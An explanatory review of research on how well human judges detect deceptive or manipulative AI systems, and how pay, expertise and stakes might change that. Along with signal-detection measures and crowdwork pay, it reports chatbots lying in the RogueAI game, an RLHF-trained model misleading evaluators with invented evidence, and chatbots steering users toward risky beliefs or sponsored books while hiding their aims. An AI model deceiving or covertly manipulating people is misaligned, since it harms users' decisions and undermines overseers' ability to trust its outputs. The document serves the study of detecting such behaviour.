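# Incentives, expertise and stakes of human judges in studies of AI deception

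## What do deception-detection studies measure, and who are the judges?

Deception detection is the task of telling deceptive statements from honest ones. Psychologists have tested how well people do it since at least the 1940s. AI researchers have recently begun similar experiments in which the liar is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The judge is the person who decides whether a statement, answer or action is deceptive. Judges in these experiments are mostly students, volunteers or online workers who lose little by being wrong. People who check AI systems for a living, and who can reject or stop what a system does, work under different conditions. They may know the field, their pay may depend on being right, and their mistakes may hurt somebody. Readers need to know what accuracy means in this research before asking whether those conditions make people more accurate.

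*RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game whose players are untrained members of the public. In one scenario, a science festival's official e-mail account has sent the organisers an offensive message, and the suspects are the two chatbots that run the festival's communications. One is responsible and is allowed to lie. The other was busy with routine checks and must answer truthfully. The player types up to four questions to each chatbot, reads the replies, and then shuts one of them off. The guilty chatbot can also tell the truth when that seems more convincing, so no single trick question is enough to identify it. A player who picks the wrong chatbot finds out immediately and loses the game, but nothing else.

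### Deception, manipulation and honest error

The designers of RogueAI assigned the role of deceiver, so there is no doubt about which chatbot it is. Outside a game, deception is harder to identify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve the term "strategic deception" for a system that systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes a model that is merely wrong or that hallucinates, meaning that it produces false or unfounded content with no aim of fooling anyone. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy, does not require an aim and defines deception as any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. A chatbot that always overstates the safety of some drug because of a quirk in its training is therefore deceptive under the taxonomy's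 definition but only mistaken under Smith and colleagues'.

Smith and colleagues also doubt whether a model instructed to play a liar is trying to deceive anyone. It may only be following instructions within a fiction, and the same doubt applies to RogueAI. This is a serious problem for engineers who want to detect deceptive intent automatically. It matters less for research on human judges, who see only the text and face much the same task whether the model intends to deceive or is playing a role, though role-played lies may possibly read differently from real ones.

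Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation, which they define as influencing people's decisions by deliberately getting around their capacity to reason. A chatbot can manipulate without lying, for example by using true statements to frighten a user into a bad investment. The definition excludes rational persuasion, which relies on facts and reasons that the listener can weigh. Researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people through crowd-working platforms and measured how far a conversation with a model shifted their beliefs and choices. Unlike tests of deception detection, these measures do not require participants to say whether the model was manipulating them, so they cannot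 show how often people notice.

People often cite studies of plain error as evidence on deception too. The best-known case is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model by rewarding answers of the sort people approve. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 freelancers and 10 students to decide, within a few minutes, whether a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the evaluators approved wrong answers more often, 65% of the time rather than 41% in one version of the reading task. The evaluators were rating correctness, and nobody established that any model was trying to fool them. People probably cite the study as evidence on deception because the trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and a wrong answer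 with a fabricated quotation looks just like a lie to an evaluator in a hurry. Wen and colleagues call a wrong answer that an evaluator approved a "false positive", whereas in lie detection an undetected error would be a miss.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the study that made the training set-up unrealistic and gave the models unusual opportunity to exploit flaws in their scoring. When they fixed these bugs in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no support for the original claims. Their criticism applies to the claim that ordinary training makes models more misleading, but doesn't affect the observation that competent evaluators approved a great many wrong answers.

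### The standard experiment

Most knowledge about human judges comes from experiments with human liars. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2022) describes the usual design. People acting as senders produce messages that the researchers know to be truthful or deceptive. Judges, who are not told which are which, try to tell them apart, and their score is the share they get right.

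*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), the central meta-analysis of this work, pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. In a typical study, about 41 people each judged 16 messages, each from a different stranger. The messages were most often on video with sound and lasted a little under a minute each. The judges had no polygraph, no training from the experimenter and no time to check facts. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges, exactly half the messages were lies.

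On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They correctly classified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. Accuracy varied little between studies. The best group averaged 73%, and fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%. Bond and DePaulo estimate that the true spread between studies, excluding sampling error, is about 4.5 percentage points. Judges did about as well with written transcripts as with video and sound, which gives some support for comparing these results with those from text chats.

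Most of the judges were college students, and only 12% of the groups had any special incentive to succeed. The share of groups with relevant occupational experience, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, was also 12%, and their scores were much like everyone else's. Levine and colleagues stress how little judges differ from one another. The standard deviation among senders is roughly seven times that among judges, since some people seem honest even when they lie, others seem shifty when they tell the truth, and most judges misjudge the same people. With so few groups given an incentive, it is probably too early to conclude that the judge's motivation also matters little.

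### Sensitivity, threshold and AUROC

The percentage of correct answers depends on both how well a judge separates lies from truths and how readily the judge calls a message deceptive. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in psychology, measures the two separately. It assumes that every message arouses some suspicion. Lies arouse slightly more on average than truths, with a great deal of overlap. The judge calls a message deceptive when the suspicion exceeds a threshold. The hit rate is the share of lies the judge calls deceptive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths the judge calls deceptive. In Bond and DePaulo's data, the hit rate is 47%. The judges believed 61% of the truths, so the false-alarm rate is 39%.

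Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the average suspicion that lies arouse and the average that truths arouse, in standard deviations. If both follow bell curves of equal width, then

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Here z(0.47) is −0.08 and z(0.39) is −0.28, so d' is about 0.20. A judge who guesses has a d' of zero, and one who gets 84% of lies and 84% of truths right has a d' of about 2. The threshold comes from the same two numbers. Their average with the sign reversed is 0.18, and a value above zero means that the judge needs more suspicion than a neutral judge would before calling something a lie. Bond and DePaulo also worked out d' separately for each of the 207 groups with the necessary data, and got a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22.

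This tilt towards "honest" is commonly called truth bias. Levine traces the term to McCornack and Parks in 1986 and measures the bias as the share of all messages, honest or not, that judges call honest. In the meta-analysis, judges called about 56% of messages honest, although only half were true.

Any claim about motivation needs to distinguish sensitivity from threshold. Suppose a bonus makes the average judge more suspicious but no better at telling lies from truths. The hit rate might rise from 47% to 60%, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 39% to 52%. If half the messages were lies, the judge would still be right 54% of the time. If the hit rate rose to 60% while false alarms stayed at 39%, d' would rise from 0.20 to 0.53 and accuracy to about 60%. The hit rate is the same in both cases, so an experimenter who counts only the lies caught can't distinguish them.

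Thresholds often shift in practice. In Bond and DePaulo's data, groups that caught more lies tended to believe fewer truths (a correlation of −0.53), and they concluded that studies differ mostly in how suspicious their judges are. Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, list incentives, instructions and expectations among the factors that move the threshold, and they want the field to stop relying on percentage correct. Bond and DePaulo were less concerned, because percentage correct and d' correlated at 0.99 across studies. Both positions are defensible, since the two measures rise and fall together when half the messages are lies and thresholds sit near the middle, but can diverge when deception is rare or judges grow very suspicious.

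Bond and DePaulo also report a d of roughly 0.40, which is easy to mistake for d'. This d is the gap between the average verdict on truths and the average verdict on lies, divided by how much judges differ from one another. Averages over several messages vary less than single impressions, so the divisor is smaller and d comes out larger than d'. If a judge hears eight truths and eight lies, for example, luck alone gives the judge's score on each set a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The judges believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, and that eight-point gap is a little under half of the standard deviation. So the d of 0.40 does not mean that people separate lies from truths twice as well as a d' of 0.20 implies.

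Some researchers have judges rate their suspicion on a scale, which allows another measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold for calling a message deceptive moves from strict to lax. The area under it equals the probability that a random deceptive message gets a more suspicious rating than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A d' of 0.20 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.56. Participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reached 0.57 with advice from a weak AI lie detector and 0.76 with advice from a strong one, which scored 0.90 by itself. The win rate in RogueAI is similar to the AUROC because the player has to say which of two chatbots is more suspicious, and being generally trusting or distrustful doesn't help with that.

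### Incentives, expertise and two kinds of stakes

Incentives are what the judge is paid for, which can be finishing the task (a flat fee) or judging well (performance-based pay). Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. All the evaluators were paid this way, so the study could not measure the bonus's effect. Expertise is what the judge knows or has practised, such as interviewing suspects or reading code.

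"High stakes" can refer to the deceiver or the judge. The deceiver's stakes are what the liar could gain or lose by lying. These can alter the messages themselves, since fear may change how both liars and truth-tellers behave. The judge's stakes are the consequences of a wrong verdict, for the judge or for other people. They cannot change a recorded message, so they can affect the verdict only through the judge's attention, effort or threshold for calling a message deceptive. Performance-based pay is a small stake of this kind, but it should be treated separately because experimenters can add it easily and because a wrong verdict at work often harms someone other than the judge.

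In a police interview with a murder suspect, the suspect may go to prison, the officer has years of practice, and a wrong verdict may free a killer or convict an innocent person. If officers did well in such interviews, nobody could tell which of these features was responsible. An experiment can vary one feature and hold the others constant. For example, a researcher could show a hundred finished RogueAI interrogations to two randomly assigned groups of online workers, paying one group a flat fee and the other an extra ten euros for each correct verdict. Both groups would read the same answers, neither would have special knowledge, and no verdict would have consequences outside the study. A reliable difference in d' would then come from the pay. If the researcher replaced the bonus group with professional testers of AI systems on the flat fee, the comparison would test the effect of expertise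 instead.

Readers in this design are given finished interrogations, so they can respond to a bonus only by reading more carefully. In the live game, a player with money at stake might ask sharper questions and draw out better evidence. The same bonus could therefore help live players but not readers.

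## How well have people detected deceptive AI in studies so far?

Candussio and colleagues ran the game RogueAI on a shared computer for three days at an Italian science festival. They explained the rules to visitors but gave no training and set no time limit. They mention no payment, so the results can serve as a baseline for play without a bonus. Visitors finished 415 games and shut off the guilty chatbot in 235 of them (56.6%), where guessing would give 50%. The margin of error is about five percentage points either way, so the players probably did a little better than guessing. Some may have played more than once, which would widen the margin.

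A player who compares two suspects has two noisy impressions instead of one, so the chance of picking the liar is Φ(d'/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve back into a proportion. The 56.6% win rate therefore corresponds to a sensitivity (d') of about 0.24, which was also the average for Bond and DePaulo's judges of human liars. The match is partly a coincidence, because the festival visitors could ask questions, while most of Bond and DePaulo's judges watched short videos. Still, these results don't suggest that people find lying chatbots much easier or harder to catch than lying strangers.

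### Clues that the players missed

Players could ask the two chatbots up to eight questions, and half asked six or fewer. Those who asked all eight won 56.4% of the time, almost exactly the average. This doesn't support the idea that a more diligent player would have won more often by asking more questions, but it doesn't rule it out either, because players who felt unsure may have been the ones who kept asking.

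The players' tactics didn't help much either. In about two thirds of the games, players asked both chatbots nearly identical questions, but this had no clear relation to winning. Players who asked about facts of the case, such as access logs or timestamps, won 53% of their games, compared with 60% for those who did not. Players who accused a chatbot outright won 51%, compared with 60% for those who never did. Either gap could be due to chance. Candussio and colleagues suggest that players who make an accusation have often already made up their minds, and that accusing a chatbot gives it a chance to deny the charge convincingly.

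The two chatbots did write differently. The deceptive one gave slightly shorter answers (71 words on average, compared with 75), used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with 17%, and asked the player questions three times as often. Candussio and colleagues used these differences, along with the use of ellipses, in a logistic regression, a formula that weights several clues to produce a probability. They fitted it on games where they knew which chatbot was the liar and tested it on games they had held back. It picked the liar 75.6% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 1.

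So the conversations contained usable clues, and a lack of evidence does not explain why the players did badly. However, the formula drew on hundreds of solved games, while players started without knowing that this particular model tends to give itself away by answering a question with a question. A simpler rule, always picking the chatbot that wrote fewer words, won 60.8% of the time, only four points more than the players. Even using that rule requires knowing in advance that this liar says less, and a player could just as reasonably expect a liar to talk too much.

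The gap may exist because the visitors, with nothing at stake, skimmed the replies, in which case a bonus should help. Or they may have read carefully but not known which clues mattered, in which case practice with feedback should help more than money. Candussio and colleagues varied neither pay nor practice, so their results fit both explanations. They also used only one model, GPT-4.1, in Italian, and another model may lie in quite different ways.

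### Checking answers against the clock

Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators for correct verdicts and recorded how hard they worked. They hired 45 people from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, for the reading task and 20 students for the programming task. After a trial round, they kept 35 for reading and 10 for programming, dropping people who just agreed with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted reasons that looked chatbot-written. Most of the remaining readers were teachers, writers, editors or students, and all the programmers knew Python.

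In the reading task, evaluators saw a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words. Evaluators had three minutes, which is too little time to read a passage that long properly, so they had to search for the relevant part or trust the argument. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own test cases.

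The evaluators judged answers from the same model before and after training on human approval, without knowing which version had written them. Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment twice, with different reward models, which are automatic scorers that stand in for human approval during training. With a scorer built from people's verdicts on this same task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65%. With one built from general preferences between chatbot replies, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. In the worst case, evaluators got 58.5% of all verdicts wrong, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

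A lack of effort doesn't explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading questions for both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Depending on the experiment, between 71% and 90% of individual evaluators got worse, so a few gullible people did not produce the result. The programming cases suggest that evaluators went wrong by relying on a few simple tests. They typically wrote only a handful, and some faulty programs from the trained model passed all of them and would probably have passed another. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which pushed evaluators to rely on the tests even more.

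The bonus also rewarded skill less than it appears to. An evaluator who guessed on every reading question would earn $2.25 a question on average, and one who was always right would earn $3, only 75 cents more. For programs, Wen and colleagues paid $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75% confidence, they paid $4 for a correct verdict and $2 for a wrong one, and they paid $2 for "unsure". An evaluator with no idea would therefore expect $5 from claiming certainty, $3 from claiming 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues wanted evaluators to commit to a verdict, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as probabilities.

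### The dispute over how the model learned to mislead

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll traced much of the result to how Wen and colleagues had trained the model. The training code cut the reading passages so short that in nearly nine cases out of ten the remaining text could not settle the question. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could reward answers only for sounding right. Under these conditions, a model can learn to give convincing answers but can hardly learn to give correct ones. The code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

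The critics first ran the original code for the reading task with the general scorer and reproduced the original pattern, in which the scorer's ratings rose while actual accuracy slipped. They then gave both the model and the scorer the whole passage, switched to a newer model that could handle the length, and had the model reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from about 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. When they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, training barely improved accuracy, but the misleading pattern did not return. The missing text therefore mattered a great deal, but it may not fully explain the original result. They did not rerun the other two experiments or use human evaluators.

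Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed scorer was part of the design. They said it represented human supervisors who have no time to check a long text, and that cutting inputs short is common in training. They also said they had never asked the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such. They maintained that the behaviour was unintended, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Their reply is fair about intent, but less convincing about whether the training pipeline was standard, as they had called it in the original paper, because they never mentioned the missing text there.

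The evaluators' verdicts remain valid either way, but the 24-point increase on reading questions comes from one unusually trained model and would poorly predict the result for any other model.

### Chatbots with hidden aims

Wen and colleagues' evaluators knew that their job was to find mistakes. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually don't suspect any. To study people in this position, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, recruited 1,035 adults in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, and paid them a flat $12 an hour. Each participant picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten exchanges. Shen and colleagues did not warn them that the chatbot might have an agenda.

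The study randomly assigned participants to six groups. In two groups the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as promoting high-risk investments. In another two its hidden aim was benign, and in the remaining two it had no hidden aim and gave balanced advice. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they believed a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. The average change in ratings, whether up or down, was about 16 points. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high among participants whose chatbot had a harmful aim.

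It is unclear whether these participants noticed anything, because Shen and colleagues asked them to rate how manipulative the chatbot had been but report no results for that question. Two trained annotators also rated a sample of 17 conversations. On a five-point scale for pursuing a hidden aim, the manipulative chatbots averaged 4.5 and the neutral ones 1.4, with almost no overlap. Unlike the participants, the annotators presumably knew what aims to look for. So a prepared reader could identify the manipulative chatbots from the transcripts, much as a fitted formula could identify the liar from the RogueAI transcripts.

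Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how often people noticed bias in a chatbot that promoted sponsored books. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, in which they had secretly marked a random fifth of the titles as sponsored. Among participants who used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who talked to a chatbot instructed to push sponsored books. When asked afterwards whether the system had seemed biased, only 22.3% of the people who had talked to this chatbot said yes. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, the figure fell to 14.6%, although fewer people (40.7%) chose a sponsored book.

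People who noticed the promotion could usually identify the sponsored books. With the pushy chatbot, 80% of the books they named as promoted were sponsored. Most of the failure therefore came from never suspecting anything, which suggests a high threshold as much as poor sensitivity. A rough calculation supports this. In another group, the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and the published figures imply that about one person in ten reported bias. If that is used as the false-alarm rate, the 22% hit rate gives a d' of about 0.5, which is higher than in typical research on human lies, and a threshold of about 1, which is far above that of Bond and DePaulo's judges. The true sensitivity may be higher, because the comparison chatbot was itself slightly biased.

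### Warnings, flags and changed beliefs

Warning people should help if they mostly fail because they don't suspect anything. Salvi and colleagues told another group beforehand that the chatbot would promote certain products, and labeled each of those products "Sponsored". Each participant's score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias. The average score rose from 17.9% to 35.1%. However, 55.5% of the warned participants still chose a sponsored book, down from 61.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

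Participants who liked the sound of a sponsored book may have been sensible to take it, because the researchers had picked the sponsored titles at random and they were no worse than the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1 at the end, and those whose chatbot pushed sponsored books kept theirs about as often as the rest. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people keeping theirs fell by only about five percentage points.

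Warnings had a much larger effect when the hidden aim was harmful. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, adapted the chatbot from Shen and colleagues' study and gave it only harmful aims. They recruited 488 Americans through Prolific at a flat $14 an hour and required each to send at least seven messages. Half used an ordinary chat window, and the rest used DISARM, an interface that displays a warning after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative and then tags each manipulative reply. Clicking a tag shows the offending phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

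Participants moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting when they saw no flags, compared with 3.3 points when they did. Those who saw flags also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3) and trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5, compared with 5.0). The group without flags still rated bias slightly above the middle of the scale, so its members apparently had some sense that the advice was slanted, even though they moved towards the promoted belief.

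Participants did not have to detect manipulation themselves, because the chatbot wrote down which tactic it would use before each reply and the interface displayed that plan. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people resist manipulation once they detect it. Nobody has such a record for a system that is really trying to deceive its users. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed with each other only moderately, and an automatic classifier hardly agreed with them. The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a participant who came to distrust everything the chatbot wrote would look just as well protected as one who learned to spot the manipulative parts. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had swayed them when they had just read on the screen that it was manipulative.

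Even with the flags in view, people often went along with the chatbot. Smith, Eslami and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages from the group with flags and found no resistance in 40.5% of them. Participants argued with the content in 28.4% and challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6%. Those who resisted less moved further towards the harmful belief (a correlation of 0.28), but challenging the chatbot's motives was not reliably linked to which way people moved. These are correlations, and people who are hard to persuade may argue more. But they suggest that knowing about manipulation and resisting it are partly separate.

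Before the main DISARM experiment, Smith, Eslami and colleagues tried an early version on 12 volunteers, all of whom had or were studying for a degree. The volunteers often noticed the chatbot's deception without help, so the flags added little, and the researchers made the deception subtler for the main experiment. In all these studies, a low detection rate partly reflects how hard to spot the researchers chose to make the deception.

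### Pay, time and expertise in these experiments

The table shows the conditions under which people judged or talked to the AI systems. Wen and colleagues' two tasks have separate rows because they used different judges, pay and time limits.

| Study | Judges | Task | Pay | Time or length | Warning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candussio and colleagues | Festival visitors, no training | Pick the lying chatbot out of two | None mentioned | No time limit, up to 8 questions | Told that one chatbot may lie | 56.6% correct |
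| Wen and colleagues, reading | 35 screened freelancers | Decide which answer is right | $3 if right, $1.50 if wrong | 3 minutes | Told to check correctness | Approval of wrong answers up from 41.0% to 65.1%, or from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Wen and colleagues, programs | 10 screened students with Python experience | Decide whether code is correct | $1 to $9, by verdict and confidence | 10 minutes | Told to check correctness | Approval of wrong programs up from 29.6% to 47.9% |
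| Shen and colleagues | 1,035 Prolific users | Discuss an everyday question | Flat, $12 an hour | 5 to 10 exchanges | None | Odds of moving towards the harmful belief doubled |
| Smith, Eslami and colleagues | 488 Prolific users | Discuss an everyday question | Flat, $14 an hour | 7 to 10 messages | Flags for half of them | Moved 15.3 points without flags, 3.3 with them |
| Salvi and colleagues | Frequent e-book readers (2,012 in all groups) | Choose a book, then report any bias | The chosen book or $1 | One shopping session | Warning and labels for one group | 22.3% noticed the pushy chatbot, 14.6% when it hid its intent |

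Two of these experiments, Candussio's and Wen's, asked people for a verdict as their main task. Only Wen and colleagues tied pay to accuracy or selected people for relevant skills. But they introduced the bonus, the screening and the tight time limit together, so nobody can tell what each contributed. No experiment in the table compared two levels of pay, or compared experts with lay people on the same material. A wrong verdict never harmed anyone outside the study.

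Comparing these studies with one another can't show how pay or screening affects judges' accuracy, because the tasks also differed. Wen and colleagues' paid and screened readers got up to 58.5% of their verdicts wrong, while the unpaid festival visitors got 43.4% wrong. But the readers worked with long passages and a model rewarded in training for sounding right, whereas the visitors compared two chatbots, one of which was telling the truth, at their own pace.

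The experiments give some idea of where money might help. Most shoppers in Salvi and colleagues' study never considered that the chatbot might be steering them, and a reward for spotting bias, announced in advance, would at least have made them look for it. The RogueAI players were already looking, but many concentrated on facts and alibis when the better clues were in the chatbot's manner, and they wouldn't have learned where to look from a bonus. Wen and colleagues' readers used all the time they had, so more time or a quicker way to check a quotation against the passage would probably have helped them more than extra money.

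## Does paying online workers more make them judge better?

None of the experiments with deceptive AI described so far compared different levels of pay. Researchers have done so for other online work, such as proofreading and labelling pictures, and their results give some idea of when a bonus would help a judge.

### How online workers are hired and paid

Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk, was for years the best-known marketplace for such work. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) describes how it operated. A client, who might be a researcher or a company, posted a task with a base payment, and any worker with the required qualifications could take it. The client then approved the work and paid for it, perhaps with a bonus, or rejected it and paid nothing. Each worker had an approval rating, the share of their past submissions that clients had accepted. MTurk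 closed on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026), but much of the research on pay was done there. Researchers on Prolific, where Shen and colleagues found their participants, also approve or reject submissions.

A fixed price per task rewards speed. Ho and colleagues paid 50 cents for tasks that they expected to take about five minutes, or $6 an hour, so a worker who finished in half the time earned $12 an hour. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues warn in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) that this kind of pricing risks rushed work. The temptation to rush is probably strongest for people who live on the income. Kauffman, who took up MTurk full-time after an illness, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) that the work was typically underpaid.

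The threat of rejection, however, gives workers a reason to be careful, because a rejected worker loses both the payment and some reputation. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, for example, admitted only people with approval ratings above 98%, so a few rejections in a hundred would have disqualified a worker. Researchers rarely reject submissions. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, examined 712,930 submissions on Prolific and found an approval rate of about 99.7%. But workers don't know that figure when they decide how carefully to work.

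### Twenty planted typos

In a study by Ho and colleagues, 1,000 MTurk workers agreed to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, with 20 planted spelling mistakes, for 50 cents. The researchers then randomly offered each worker no bonus, an extra dollar regardless of performance, or an extra dollar for finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers found. They also told half the workers that finding one typo guaranteed the 50 cents, and the first typo was near the top of the page. With and without this guarantee, the three bonus offers made six pay schemes.

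Without the guarantee, workers who could earn the quality bonus found 1.3 more typos on average than those with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar regardless also found 1.3 more. Both differences were barely statistically significant. The quality bonus was cheaper because fewer than half the workers earned it. Workers offered that bonus cost an average of 97 cents each, compared with $1.50 for those who got the dollar regardless.

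People worked harder when everyone got an extra dollar. Ho and colleagues think this is because workers did not regard the money as certain, since a client could always reject their work. Workers who were guaranteed payment found 1.5 fewer typos than those who were not when there was no bonus, and 1.3 fewer when everyone got the dollar, which supports this explanation. Flat pay therefore seems to act as a weak form of performance-based pay. The guarantee made no significant difference to workers trying for the quality bonus, perhaps because they already had a clear target.

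Fear of rejection probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The published differences imply that the extra dollar led even workers with guaranteed pay, who had little to fear, to find about 1.5 more typos. They may not have fully believed the guarantee, or they may have been returning a favour. Ho and colleagues tested the second explanation with another task, in which workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. Workers who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as workers who accepted 50 cents and then learned of an extra dollar, so gratitude for a pleasant surprise doesn't seem to explain much.

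In the picture task, workers who could earn a dollar by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than all the others, including those who got $1.50 regardless of performance. This result is more relevant to deception detection than the proofreading result. Half the pairs were identical and half were different, so workers could not have raised their scores much just by reporting differences more readily. The bonus therefore probably made them better at telling identical pairs from different ones, although Ho and colleagues report only total scores.

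In another round of proofreading, a bonus of five cents had little or no effect, and larger bonuses helped with diminishing returns. Across the whole range, each extra dollar was associated with finding 1.4 more typos. The difficulty of the target mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers improved by about the same amount whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found, though the result for the 25% target was less certain. A target of 100% did not clearly help, and some workers may have given up on it.

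### Tasks that respond to effort

Ho and colleagues explain these results with a simple model. A worker chooses a quality of work, q, to maximise

U(q) = p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q)

where p is the base payment, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the cost to the worker of producing that quality, in time and trouble. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about getting paid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a worker will take care only if it raises their expected pay by at least 30 cents. On a 50-cent task, if care raises the chance that the work is accepted from 90% to 100%, it adds only five cents, so the worker does a quick job. A $1 bonus that a careful worker has a 70% chance of earning and a careless one a 20% chance would add another 50 cents, so the worker would take care. A five-cent bonus with the same odds would add only two and a half cents, which is too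 little. Even a $1 bonus would make no difference if careful work hardly changed the chance of earning it.

Camerer and Hogarth had already reviewed 74 papers and suggested that performance-based pay helps mainly on effort-responsive tasks, where trying harder produces better work. To test this online, Ho and colleagues added two transcription tasks and used time spent as a proxy for effort.

| Task | Did workers on flat pay do better if they took longer? | Effect of a $1 quality bonus |
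|---|---|---|
| Finding typos | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | About 1.3 more typos |
| Comparing pictures | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per minute | More correct answers |
| Transcribing handwriting | No reliable link | Little or none |
| Transcribing accented speech | No reliable link | None found |

The two failures probably have different causes. Workers on flat pay already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% right with the accented speech, but paying for accuracy apparently didn't help people make out words they otherwise couldn't.

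Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at a flat rate before offering a bonus, to see whether people who spend longer produce better work. This test is useful but rough. Conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate, which would make effort look more useful than it is, while people who are struggling may also be slow, which would hide a real benefit. The recommendation is also based on only four tasks.

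The idea helps explain why higher pay failed to improve work in earlier studies, which Ho and colleagues review. Mason and Watts (2009) found that better-paid workers completed more tasks but did not do them better. Ho and colleagues suspect that the instructions in that study settled what counted as acceptable work, so workers did not have to guess how much to do. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality, but their bonus was only three cents on top of 30. Yin and colleagues (2013) offered bonuses of four to 32 cents on a base of one cent, and the size of the bonus made no difference. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base pay, and every group was offered one, so everyone may already have been trying hard. These explanations are plausible, but Ho and colleagues did not rerun the older experiments to check them.

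### Clearer rules and check questions

Extra effort does little for people who don't know what to look for. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) reports a study in which 307 people recruited through Prolific decided whether 100 photographs of building entrances showed barrier-free access for wheelchair users. Some received detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, while others received an incomplete version or only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were correct. This rewarded skill much more sharply than Wen and colleagues' payments for reading questions did. Someone who guessed had about a 5% chance of the bonus, compared with about 53% for someone who was right three quarters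 of the time.

People with the detailed rules got 85.6% of the pictures right, compared with 74.9% for those with the general standard. The bonus was associated with a much smaller difference, 80.1% with it against 78.2% without it, and its effect was statistically significant only among people with the detailed rules. Yet people with the bonus spent 27% longer on each picture, so they evidently did try harder.

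Part of the advantage of the rules came from the scoring. One of the researchers decided the correct answers by applying the detailed rules, so a participant who had seen only the general standard could lose a point for accepting an easy ramp with no handrail. Studies of deception can have the same problem. If the researchers count a misleading but literally true answer as deceptive without telling the judges, some judges will be marked wrong because they use another definition.

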